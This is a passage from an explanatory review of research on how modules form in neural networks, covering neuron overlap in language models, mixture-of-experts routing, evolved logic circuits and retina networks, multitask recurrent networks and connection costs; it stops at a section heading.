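One explanation for modules in the brain is that active neurons use a lot of energy, so using only a few for each job saves energy. Language model training doesn't penalise the number of active neurons, and Han and colleagues conclude that modules can form without that pressure. They propose that avoiding interference may be enough. For instance, predicting the end of a detective novel might require logic, guesses about motives and knowledge of how bullets travel at once. If the same neurons handled all three, the signals could get mixed up, and training that improved one skill could damage another.

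The first conclusion holds up well, but the second depends on how much of the model is modular, and the top 0.1% of neurons are the most favourable place to look. When Han and colleagues lengthened the lists, the gap between the domains narrowed:

| Neurons counted per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Expected from random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
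| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out, but the last column shows that this explains only a small part of the rise in overlap across domains, from 3.0% to 10.2%. Once the lists include 5% of the neurons, tasks from different domains share nearly as many as tasks from the same domain. The ablations showed a similar pattern. In one 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy by 43% on tasks in its own domain and by 17% on tasks in the others. These results suggest that each domain has a few specialised neurons and shares a much larger population with the other domains.

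The size of the effect also depends on the kind of ablation. The main test inserts values from the wrong problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the same neurons to zero in the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy within the domain fell by only 8.5% for language, 6.2% for formal reasoning, 3.7% for physical reasoning and 1.5% for social reasoning. The drops were still larger within domains than across them, but they are small enough that other parts of the model must either do most of the work in each domain or take over when the "module" is removed.

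A simpler explanation than interference is that different subjects have different inputs and outputs. In the adding experiments in the last section, networks used separate weights for two identical sums just because the numbers entered and left in different places. Physics and arithmetic questions likewise differ in their words and answers, and that alone might send them through different neurons. Han and colleagues studied six finished models without varying any pressure during training, so they cannot tell these explanations apart. The six models are also not independent tests, since they probably learned from much the same public text.

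### Overlap before any learning

To find out when the division appears, Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from the start of training. They ran attribution patching at every training step on 14 of the same kinds of task: 8 on language, 4 on physical reasoning and 2 on social reasoning. They trained the model twice, at different numerical precisions.

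Their clearest result concerns three tasks on agreement in number. In the first, "that" goes with "boy" and "those" with "boys". The second is the same with irregular nouns, such as "axis" and "axes". In the third, an adjective comes in between, as in "this bad dish" and "these bad dishes". Before the first training step, when every weight was still random, the first two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Each shared less than 3% with the adjective task. (These figures are not comparable with the 12.9% above, because Li and Li count the top 1% of neurons and divide by the length of one list. On the other measure, 15.3% would be about 8%.)

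A network that has learned nothing cannot have divided up its work, so this overlap must come from the prompts and the method. Li and Li leave the cause open, but their results suggest a simple one. About 40% of the top neurons for the first two tasks were in the first layer, but none of those for the adjective task were. Attribution patching scores neurons at the last token before the answer. In the first two tasks, that token is "that" or "those", so it differs between the two versions. In the adjective task, it is "bad" in both. The attention and feed-forward steps of a layer run side by side in Pythia models, so first-layer neurons receive only the current token. Their activity on "bad" is therefore identical in both versions, and they all score exactly zero.

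That would also explain much of the low overlap with the adjective task, since many of the top neurons for the other two tasks are in a layer that the adjective task cannot use. It doesn't obviously fit one of Li and Li's tests, in which the first-layer neurons stayed on the list after a random word was inserted before the noun. That result makes sense only if the inserted words differed between the two versions.

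The overlap between the first two tasks stayed at 13–16% for 17 steps of training. It then jumped by 7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15 at step 80, ending at 53–61%. The other run had similar jumps at steps 23–25 and 74–75. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was rising throughout. Li and Li argue that it does not explain the jumps, because they did not grow as fast as the rate did, but they did not test this by training with a constant rate. The shared group's membership was also unstable. Of the 2,303 neurons that ever belonged to it in one run, 165 were there at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 joined or left at least three times.

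The physical tasks showed no such change. The model barely learned them, and except briefly at steps 19–23, two physical tasks overlapped about as much as a physical task and one from another domain. Li and Li's working hypothesis is that neurons separate only in domains that the model is learning, which fits the GPT-2 control. But this model was learning only one domain, and the tasks that came together were two versions of the same grammar rule.

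Two runs of one small model, over the first 165 steps at most, are enough to show that substantial overlap between tasks can exist before any learning. An overlap score therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline, just as a modularity score needs shuffled weights. Han and colleagues did not run attribution patching on untrained copies of their six models. Li and Li also found, in artificial test sentences, that changing the answer words replaced about 85% of a task's top neurons. Han and colleagues' controls for meaning compared the prompts but not the answers, so part of the overlap between arithmetic tasks might come from neurons that help to write numbers.

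This study cannot show how the four domains separate in a large model, because the small model never learned the physical or social tasks. Li and Li go too far in claiming that avoiding interference cannot be the origin of modules because the overlap came first. That early overlap was between two nearly identical grammar tasks, while the interference argument is about keeping grammar, physics and arithmetic apart. Li and Li plan to test a 2.8-billion-parameter model, which they expect to be large enough to learn the physical tasks and separate them.

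### Does a single neuron have a single job?

Counting the neurons two tasks share is a good measure of shared computation only if a neuron is a meaningful unit. For years, most interpretability researchers (who try to explain how networks compute their answers) thought it was not. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons responded to arbitrary mixtures of inputs, two tasks could share a neuron by accident, or do the same computation with different neurons.

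Several studies from 2026 point the other way. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one 32-billion-parameter model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on how much weak activity is counted and on what "one thing" means. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

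Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Bible, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits described with neurons need as few parts as circuits described with features extracted by a separately trained network.

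These findings make neuron counts more trustworthy, because if most neurons have one main job, two tasks that share neurons probably share some computation. But the findings do not show that the neurons form modules. The "John" neuron has a single job but is used for questions about both computing and religion, so a network could consist entirely of such neurons and have no boundary between domains.

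The top 0.1% of neurons is small compared with the shares found in other measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on every token in a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% is still 78 times the share of neurons that Han and colleagues counted for each task. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token grew about twentyfold.

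These figures count every neuron that matters for a token, including those that do routine work on any text, whereas attribution patching picks out those that affect the choice between two answers, so the two counts don't conflict. But the division into four domains is clear only among a small minority of the neurons a model uses.

### Why experts do not become specialists in a topic

A mixture of experts looks like a natural way to get modules. In a language model, each layer has its own set of experts, and for every token the router gives each expert a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It then picks the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is

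$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}p_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the token's internal representation, $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes from it, $p_i$ is that expert's probability and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of chosen experts. Many designs also include an expert that is always on. Because most experts sit idle on any one token, a model can have many more parameters without much more computation.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts they went to in a standard mixture-of-experts model. The groups were kinds of words, such as prepositions, proper names, forms of "to be" and definite articles, rather than subjects such as medicine or poetry. Any document contains all these kinds of words, so its tokens spread across most of the experts, and one could not keep just a small set of experts to handle medicine.

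Part of the reason is that the router chooses experts separately for each token, and it may be easier to base that choice on the word itself than on the subject of the whole document. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives another reason. Without some correction, routers tend to send everything to a few experts, so engineers add a penalty for uneven use. If they calculate the penalty over a small batch containing only a few documents, it pushes the router to spread those documents over all the experts, so tokens on the same topic have to go to different experts.

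Lasy and colleagues also argue that experts benefit from covering unrelated topics. Recipes and computer code rarely appear in the same passage, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Two medical topics often appear together, so they are less suited to sharing an expert. This is the reverse of the prediction that avoiding interference gives each domain its own module. Avoiding interference probably separates domains that tend to occur together and groups those that don't.

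To find out what experts specialise in, Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activity using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea. For every expert in a layer, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning and counted the groups each expert's features covered. An expert with a single narrow topic would cover one group. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for 20 features scattered at random. One expert covered both instructions in the C programming language and "spices and herbs".

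One group is a strict standard, because a true medical expert might reasonably cover anatomy, drugs and surgery, which could fall into three groups. But eleven is far more than three, and closer to random than to a single topic. Lasy and colleagues also had an AI model write a description of each expert from its features, and a second model use that description to predict whether the expert was active in a passage. On a score that balances misses against false alarms, these predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. Predicting from the tokens that most often went to the expert scored 0.30, and always answering "active" would score 0.26. So individual tokens predict some of the routing, but descriptions that list unrelated topics predict it better.

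An expert can handle both the code and the herbs even if each of its neurons has one main job, because different neurons can do each task. The boundaries engineers draw around experts are therefore poor guides to where one function ends and another begins. Lasy and colleagues discuss reports of experts that seem to specialise in a language or in refusing unsafe requests. They accept that the experts take part in those jobs, but argue that nobody has shown that the experts do nothing else.

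### Giving each document its own set of experts

Wang and colleagues changed the training so that experts would form usable groups. Their model, EMO, has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token, and 128 experts in each layer. They relied on the fact that all the tokens in a document usually share a topic. For each document, the router:

1. averages its probabilities over all the document's tokens;
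2. keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool;
3. sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest;
4. chooses each token's eight experts from within the pool.

Nobody labels the topics, and different documents can have different pools. The pool size $d$ varies at random from document to document, between 8 and 127, because models trained with a fixed size worked well only at that size. Wang and colleagues also had to calculate the penalty for uneven use over many more documents. With the usual small batches, the penalty spread each document's tokens across different experts while the pool confined them to a shared set, and training became unstable. This result supports Lasy and colleagues' account of why standard experts fail to specialise by topic.

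As a whole, EMO was about as good as a standard mixture of experts with the same design and the same trillion tokens of training text. It was within two percentage points on all five sets of tests, although it was slightly behind on four of them. The difference appeared when Wang and colleagues chose the most relevant experts for one subject, such as physics or history, and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by the standard model |
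|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

With all its experts, the standard model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Guessing gives 25%, so a 15-point loss would leave the model barely better than chance. EMO scored 42.8% with all its experts and 39.9% with an eighth of them. Five example questions were usually enough to choose the experts.

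EMO's experts also grouped tokens differently, into categories such as health, news reporting, US politics, and film and book reviews. This is emergent modularity in the sense that no one decided what the groups would be. But standard training of the same architecture on the same text did not produce it, so having many topics to learn was not enough here. EMO's training added a limit on how many experts a document could use, similar to the limits on activity discussed in a later section.

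Groups of experts should also do badly on tasks that cut across topics, and EMO's subsets did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous questions than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left these questions out of their averages because they don't belong to any one subject. That is reasonable for testing specialisation, but it means the small losses in the table apply only when the user knows the subject in advance.

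The constraint worked best when applied from the start of training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its trillion tokens and added the document pools for only the last 50 billion. With a quarter of its experts, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, against 41.4% for EMO, so late training recovered a good part of the modularity but not all of it. To test updating one module separately, they trained a 32-expert subset further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but did not do as well as the subset on its own.

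## Do varied or changing tasks push a network towards modules?

Language models learn every subject from one long mixture of text, and only a small share of their neurons specialise by domain. Living things, by contrast, have needs that change over time, and they often reuse old abilities to meet new needs. An animal that moves somewhere colder needs a new way to keep warm but can still digest food as before. Many researchers suspect that these conditions produce modules. Modules could form because tasks change over time, because there are many tasks, or because the tasks share subtasks. These are separate claims, but most experiments vary at least two of these factors at once.

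### Goals that change but keep their parts

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits on a computer. The circuits consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. In each generation, the program favoured the circuits that gave the most right answers, copied them and made random changes to the wiring. The goal was to compute

$$(X\ \text{XOR}\ Y)\ \text{AND}\ (Z\ \text{XOR}\ W)$$

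where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is 1. An engineer would build one block for each XOR and a third block to combine their answers. Evolution towards this fixed goal produced circuits that worked but had no such blocks.

Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and a second that used OR instead of AND. Both goals need the same two XORs and differ only in how they combine them. The circuits became modular under these "modularly varying goals". Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with a version of Q that subtracts the average for randomly wired networks, so chance clusters don't explain the difference.

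They explain the result by how many mutations separate solutions to the two goals. Many wirings solve the AND goal, but most would need many changes to solve the OR goal. After each switch, the circuits that are only a mutation or two from solving the new goal leave the most copies. After many switches, the whole population consists of circuits that solve one goal and are close to solving the other. A circuit with one block per XOR is like this, because only the gates that combine the blocks have to change. In this account, modularity evolves only because modular circuits adapt quickly.

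The fixed goal involved neither change nor a second goal with shared parts, so this experiment cannot show that change alone would be enough to push a network towards modules.

A common objection is that few natural environments may change in this way. The mechanism works only if goals keep the same parts as they change, and if old goals return before the population has drifted far from their solutions. Some environments hardly change, and others change in ways that affect many abilities at once. If a goal returned only after a million generations, lineages that had stayed close to its solution would have gained nothing from doing so in the meantime.

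### An attempt to define a "modular" change

Kashtan and Alon did not define which changes count as modular. In 2022 a small team on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, tried to define this for training that alternates between two losses. They called the change modular if there are two networks, one that does well on the first loss and one that does well on the second, whose weights differ only inside one module.

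A reader soon pointed out a flaw in this definition. Networks often have far more weights than they need. If a tenth of the weights is enough for either task, a network can switch tasks by changing only that tenth, while the other nine tenths stay the same and do nothing. Switching between any two such tasks then counts as a modular change, even if they have nothing in common. The team accepted the criticism. A corrected definition would at least have to require the shared weights to contribute to both tasks.

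The definition also requires only that a modular solution exists, so the team needed a reason why training would find it. They argued that modularity makes the search after each switch smaller. If the module that must change holds a tenth of the weights, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. How much faster this makes gradient descent depends on how training time grows with the number of weights. Near a solution, the team suspected that it grows somewhere between the square root of that number and the number itself, so a tenfold smaller search would be roughly three to ten times faster. Further away, where training can get stuck, they expected a larger gain.

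These were estimates, and the team did not test them by training networks with gradient descent. The argument also has a gap. Evolution keeps a population, so lineages that adapt slowly die out, but gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, with no faster rival to replace it if it adapts slowly.

In its own experiment, the team repeated a second test from 2005, in which Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny neural networks instead of circuits. The networks had to recognise certain patterns on the left and right halves of a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. The goal alternated between detecting patterns on both halves and detecting a pattern on at least one half. In the original, the networks evolved one module for each half and a small final part that combined them. In the 2022 repeat, the networks were non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation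 rates, population sizes and selection rules.

The team suggested that repeating the same switch between goals favours networks tuned to that switch, and that some non-modular networks may need even fewer changes to make it than a modular one. This could happen because both goals depend only on how many of the two patterns, left and right, are present. "Left and right" is true when the count is 2, and "left or right" is true when it is at least 1. A network that computes only this count can therefore switch goals by changing one threshold, and its early units can mix the two halves freely.

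If this is right, the solution is to draw each new goal at random from a large set with the same subtasks and never repeat one. The team proposed this experiment but had not yet run it. They also suggested that their search might have been unable to find modular solutions. They had used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon for choosing parents, and had not tried the logic circuits. The failure shows that the effect is less robust than its fame suggests, but it does not refute the circuit result. In 2013, another group did evolve modular networks on the same retina task, but by limiting connections, which the next section covers.

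### Twenty tasks at once

In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks on a fixed mixture of many related tasks. Their main network was recurrent, with 256 units, and learned 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In the simplest, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus. In others it must respond in the opposite direction, remember the stimulus during a delay, or pick the stronger of two stimuli. An input cue tells the network which task to do. The tasks came in random order throughout training.

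Yang and colleagues wanted to know which units served which tasks. For each unit and each task, they measured how much the unit's activity varied between different stimuli, and called this the task variance, TV. To compare tasks A and B, they calculated

$$\text{FTV}=\frac{\text{TV}(A)-\text{TV}(B)}{\text{TV}(A)+\text{TV}(B)}$$

for each unit. A unit with variances of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5. A score near 1 or −1 marks a unit that serves only one of the tasks, and a score near 0 marks one that serves both equally.

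The units formed about 15 clusters, which corresponded more to subtasks than to whole tasks. In two of the tasks, the network receives two kinds of information and must ignore one. Most units fell into three groups, one for the first task, one for the second and one for both. When Yang and colleagues silenced the first group, the network failed the first task but still did the other decision tasks. When they silenced the shared group, the network did worse on every decision task. The two task-specific groups apparently selected the relevant information and passed it to the shared group, which made the decision.

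The networks that learned the same addition twice did not show this kind of reuse. Their two sums used different input and output units, whereas all 20 of Yang's tasks use the same input and output units, so a shared decision group needs very little extra routing. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports similar reuse on a comparable collection of tasks. There, different tasks share patterns in how activity evolves, such as a set of stable states that can hold a memory.

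The network could even combine some subtasks when its cues were combined. Yang and colleagues gave it the cue for "respond in the opposite direction", plus the cue for "wait, then respond", minus the cue for "respond". The network waited and then responded in the opposite direction, as if it had received that task's own cue. This method failed for tasks that required matching two stimuli, so the reuse was only partial.

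These results support the claim about shared subtasks, since the clusters matched the parts that tasks had in common. A stronger test would compare these networks with networks trained on the same number of tasks with no subtasks in common.

Varied tasks were not sufficient, however. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different designs, and the number of clusters depended most on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. With two functions that keep growing as the input grows (ReLU and softplus), more than 80% of the networks formed more than five clusters. With two that level off (tanh and a version of tanh that is never negative), about 80% formed only two, the fewest the method allowed. Yang and colleagues left the reason open. The ability of units to fall silent during some tasks does not by itself explain the difference, because units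 with the non-negative tanh can also do this.

Some of this difference depends on how one looks for modules. Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 of these tasks and compared two that share no subtask: responding away from a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In softplus networks, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, and silencing units gave a double dissociation of 0.59. In tanh networks, only 30% of units specialised. The tanh networks are the ones mentioned earlier, in which the tasks separated only when the researchers rotated or stretched the space of activities.

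### When the same input needs different answers

Tasks can also push a network towards modules by conflicting with each other. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied rules that depend on the situation. For example, a shopper should choose a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one to eat later in the week. A single output unit that adds up weighted evidence cannot follow this rule from ripeness and day alone, because ripeness counts for a banana on one day and against it on the other. The layer before the output has to reorganise the information first.

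One solution is to use some hidden units only for "today" and others only for "tomorrow". Within each group the rule is simple again. Another is to use some units only for ripe bananas and others only for unripe ones, in which case the answer within each group depends only on the day.

A second task might be to choose large bananas for today and small ones for tomorrow. Splitting by ripeness no longer helps, because among ripe bananas the answer still depends on both size and day. Splitting by size works for the second task but not the first. Splitting by day works for both, and for any further task whose rule is simple within each day. Johnston and Fusi show that as the number of tasks grows, the other splits quickly stop working, while splitting by context (here, the day) always works. This is a precise argument for why variety might matter even when tasks don't change over time or share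 subtasks.

They tested it in networks with one hidden layer, trained on between one and 20 tasks in each of two contexts. The result depended on the form of the input. When each feature arrived separately, the hidden units divided into a group for each context, whether there was one task or ten. At the other extreme, the inputs blended the features, so that a unit might respond only to one combination, such as a green square, and the hidden units did not divide into groups. The output can then learn the right answer for each combination, so the network does not need to split the problem up.

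Even with blended inputs, training on enough tasks led the network to use separate directions of activity for the two contexts, much like the hidden divisions in the tanh networks. The network formed no modules of either kind only when the inputs were blended and the tasks were few, so the number of tasks mattered most where the input did not already favour separate units. Johnston and Fusi attribute the early split with separate features to learning speed. Several possible solutions compete during training, and the one that learns fastest takes over. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the result from context-dependent rules to complex behaviour more generally, but keeps the condition that the input must have few independent dimensions.

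The range of examples within a task matters too. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives conditions for units to separate two quantities, such as an animal's position and the reward it expects. The data must cover a wide enough spread of combinations of the two quantities, but the quantities need not be statistically independent. The theory could explain why some recordings from the brain's entorhinal cortex show cells that mix position and reward while others show separate cells. Similarly, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a later version of Béna and Goodman's work on paired digits, reports that their sub-networks could specialise only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable. Adding tasks should therefore do little to produce modules if the parts of those tasks never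 vary separately in the training data.

### Too many tasks for the network

A simpler test of variety is to train the same network on more and more tasks. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, did this with Yang's 20 tasks and computed Q from the connections between recurrent units. In networks of 64 or 32 units, the number of tasks had no visible effect on Q, but in networks of 25 or 16 units, Q rose with the number of tasks. Wu and Gu conclude that modules form when a network must handle many tasks with too few units, perhaps because it then has to reuse the same circuits.

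The smallest networks also did worse on the tasks, so higher Q coincided with incomplete learning. That makes reuse harder to establish, since a network can have clustered connections without having learned what the tasks share. Wu and Gu also compared raw Q scores without shuffled copies as a baseline, so the rise may not come from how the connections are arranged.

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* also supports a link between modularity and capacity. Recurrent networks trained on several tasks were more modular than those trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. This fits the earlier finding that networks learning one scrambled image task after another shared weights only when they ran out of free ones.

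Wu and Gu also changed the network over time instead of the tasks. They started with 84 units and no connections between them, and added 10 connections after every 500 batches of training until there were 800, about 11% of the number possible. These networks ended up more modular than networks that had all 800 connections from the start. This held even when the new connections were placed at random, so a preference for short connections cannot be the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that the growing networks began learning with very few connections, and later learning had to fit around what was already there. This explanation concerns the order in which a network gains connections, so it is not evidence about the effect of changing goals.

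### Does the order of the tasks matter?

Testing whether changing tasks over time makes networks more modular requires comparing networks that learn the same tasks mixed together with networks that learn them one after another. The two such comparisons gave conflicting results. In *Task-structured Modularity*, networks that learned tasks incrementally were the most modular, ahead of those that learned several at once, and they kept more of their performance when the researchers pruned connections.

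Yang and colleagues found that units specialised less when networks learned tasks in sequence than when training mixed the tasks together. Their sequential method protected the weights most important to earlier tasks, to keep the network from forgetting them. For two tasks that each require ignoring one kind of information, mixed training had produced a separate group of units for each task and a shared group. After sequential training, most units served both tasks. Networks with some of their weights frozen gave similar results, as did recordings from the frontal cortex of a monkey that had learned two such tasks.

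Part of the disagreement may arise because Yang and colleagues measured what units do, while Wu and Gu's Q measures connections. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) note in *Growing Brains* that recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared parts can form functional clusters without matching clusters of strong connections. Protecting old weights may also matter. If training on a new task cannot change the weights that an old task relies on, the new task has to build on units already in use, which would make units serve several tasks.

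Neither comparison reproduces the conditions of the 2005 experiment. Kashtan and Alon brought each goal back every 40 generations, so circuits that stayed close to the old solution had an advantage. In Yang's sequence, the network trained on each task for one period and did not return to it. Only the protection of old weights kept the network near its earlier solutions, and that protection did not favour designs that would be easy to change back.

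## Does a cost on connections produce modules?

Unlike the pressures in the last section, which came from the tasks, a cost on connections applies whatever the task is. Animals face such a cost because they have to grow and maintain each connection between neurons, supply energy for its signals and wait for those signals to arrive. These demands increase with the number and length of the connections. Since modules have few links between them, a pressure to remove links might create modules even if modularity had no benefit of its own.

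### An early dispute about short connections

Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, trained networks that favoured connections between spatially close units. The networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and the parts of recurrent networks operated more independently of each other. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, noted that other researchers had questioned how general these results were because they did not reappear with other learning rules.

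The study they cite, Bullinaria's *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001), tested something slightly different, namely whether modules help a network to learn at all. Bullinaria did not penalise long connections, and mentions the 1992 result as established. The task was to identify which of nine shapes appeared on a grid of 5 × 5 pixels, and in which of nine places. The networks learned this by gradient descent, while their design evolved over generations. Their genes set how many of the 18 hidden units sent signals only to the shape outputs, only to the place outputs, or to both.

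The outcome depended on the error measure used in training. With the sum of squared errors, the shared units almost disappeared and two modules evolved. With cross-entropy, another standard measure, nearly every hidden unit came to serve both tasks, and these networks learned better than the modular ones.

Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, traces this to the error measure. Each output unit passes its total through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. With squared errors, each correction is proportional to the slope of that curve, which is close to zero when an output is completely wrong as well as when it is right. If learning one task pushes an output for the other task to the wrong end of the curve, the network can hardly correct it. Separate modules avoid this interference. Cross-entropy cancels the slope, so the network corrects bad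 errors quickly and can share units between tasks. The modules had therefore evolved to make up for a weakness in the learning rule. When Bullinaria let the error measure evolve too, it became almost pure cross-entropy, and the networks stayed non-modular whether they had 9 hidden units or 1,000.

Modules returned once Bullinaria limited the fraction of possible connections a network could have, regardless of their length. As the limit tightened from 100% to 50%, the number of shared hidden units fell almost linearly to about zero, and it stayed there under tighter limits. Counting the links predicts this decline. There are nine shape outputs and nine place outputs, so a shared hidden unit needs 18 outgoing links and a specialised one needs nine. If a fraction $p$ of the hidden units is shared, the network uses $(1+p)/2$ of the possible outgoing links, which reaches one half when $p$ is zero.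 Evolution seems to have met the limit by cutting whole blocks of links instead of thinning them all evenly.

Bullinaria laid out the possible network designs in advance, so the experiment shows that modules are the better design when connections are limited, but not that a network would develop them unaided. The result also depended on the task. For one pair of simple classification tasks, modules evolved even with no limit on connections.

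Connection length seems to matter when the designer specifies less of the network's layout. In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria describes an earlier simulation with Bowers in which connections grew along chemical gradients, as they do in an embryo. No modules appeared until the researchers limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. This supports the 1992 result.

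### Evolving networks that pay for their connections

Clune and colleagues tested the effect of a connection cost directly, using networks that did not learn during their lifetimes. They trace the idea that modules are a side effect of saving on wiring to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, in 1899. Their main task was Kashtan and Alon's eight-pixel retina problem, but instead of alternating between goals, the networks always had to detect whether both halves of the retina contained a target pattern.

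Each network had eight inputs, one output and three hidden layers of at most eight, four and two units. Its weights could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and mutations could add or remove connections. In every generation, the program tested each of 1,000 networks on all 256 possible images and bred from the better ones. Half of the runs selected networks only for more right answers. The other half also selected for a lower connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. The program calculated this cost after placing the hidden units where the total would be smallest. It took the cost into account only 25% of the time so that accuracy would matter more. Clune and colleagues ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations.

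| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Right answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to switch from "both" to "either" (median) | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to switch from "either" to "both" (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

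The last two rows come from a separate test. Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfect networks of each kind, gave them a new goal with the same two subproblems, and let them keep evolving. A modular network, like Kashtan and Alon's circuits, only has to change how it combines its parts. But these networks had never faced a change of goal before this test, so their faster adaptation was a by-product of evolving to have fewer connections.

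Clune and colleagues suggest that the connection cost improved accuracy because networks with fewer connections have fewer weights to get right. They also searched for the most accurate network at every combination of cost and Q. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including among high-cost, non-modular designs, so selecting for accuracy alone does not push evolution away from those designs. Below a certain cost, however, perfect networks became more modular as cost fell.

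*Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* supports the idea that modules need some push of this kind. Tosh (2016) started from the finding that large modular networks process some tasks slightly more efficiently than non-modular ones, but when the connections evolved gradually, every simulation got stuck at a non-modular design. Evolution might reach the better modular designs by duplicating whole parts of a network instead of by small steps.

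### Checking that the cost is responsible

A cost on length could produce modules trivially, because the left inputs sit next to each other and so do the right ones. Clune and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a cost on the number of connections rather than their length, and again found significantly higher accuracy and modularity. They also kept the cost on length but scrambled the positions of the inputs. The median Q was 0.35, which did not differ significantly from the result with orderly inputs. The modules therefore do not depend on a layout that matches the task.

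Adding a second goal can change how an evolutionary search behaves, so in one control Clune and colleagues assigned each network a random number and made a high number the second goal instead of a low connection cost. These networks were significantly less modular than those selected for low connection costs. In a second control, also without a connection cost, they made mutations that removed connections up to ten times as likely as those that added them. The networks did not end up with fewer connections or with modules, so selection has to reward having fewer connections.

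The control with a non-modular task is less reassuring. The networks had to say whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Networks with a connection cost still had a much higher Q than those without one, though lower than on the original task. Clune and colleagues also found that randomly generated networks, which solve no task, tend to be more modular when their connection cost is low. As the first section showed, even random graphs with few links can have a high Q, and the study compared raw Q scores without subtracting the score of randomly rewired copies. Part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 is therefore probably due to the networks having fewer connections. The split between left and right inputs is better evidence, because sparsity alone would not make the groups match the halves of the task.

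Clune and colleagues also tested changing goals. A connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and combining the two produced more than the cost alone. The cost also increased modularity when goals changed too slowly to have much effect. In these experiments, changing goals raised modularity on the retina task, unlike in the 2022 repeat described in the last section.

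Results were similar on two other tasks, both logic problems, one with five separate XORs and one with nested XORs. Networks with a connection cost formed a module for each part of the problem in nearly every run, and networks without the cost almost never did. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* extends the result to evolved networks that also learn during their lives. Those with a connection cost were more modular, learned new associations faster and performed better over several simulated years. All of these networks were evolved, and they are tiny by modern standards.

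### Modules built from smaller modules

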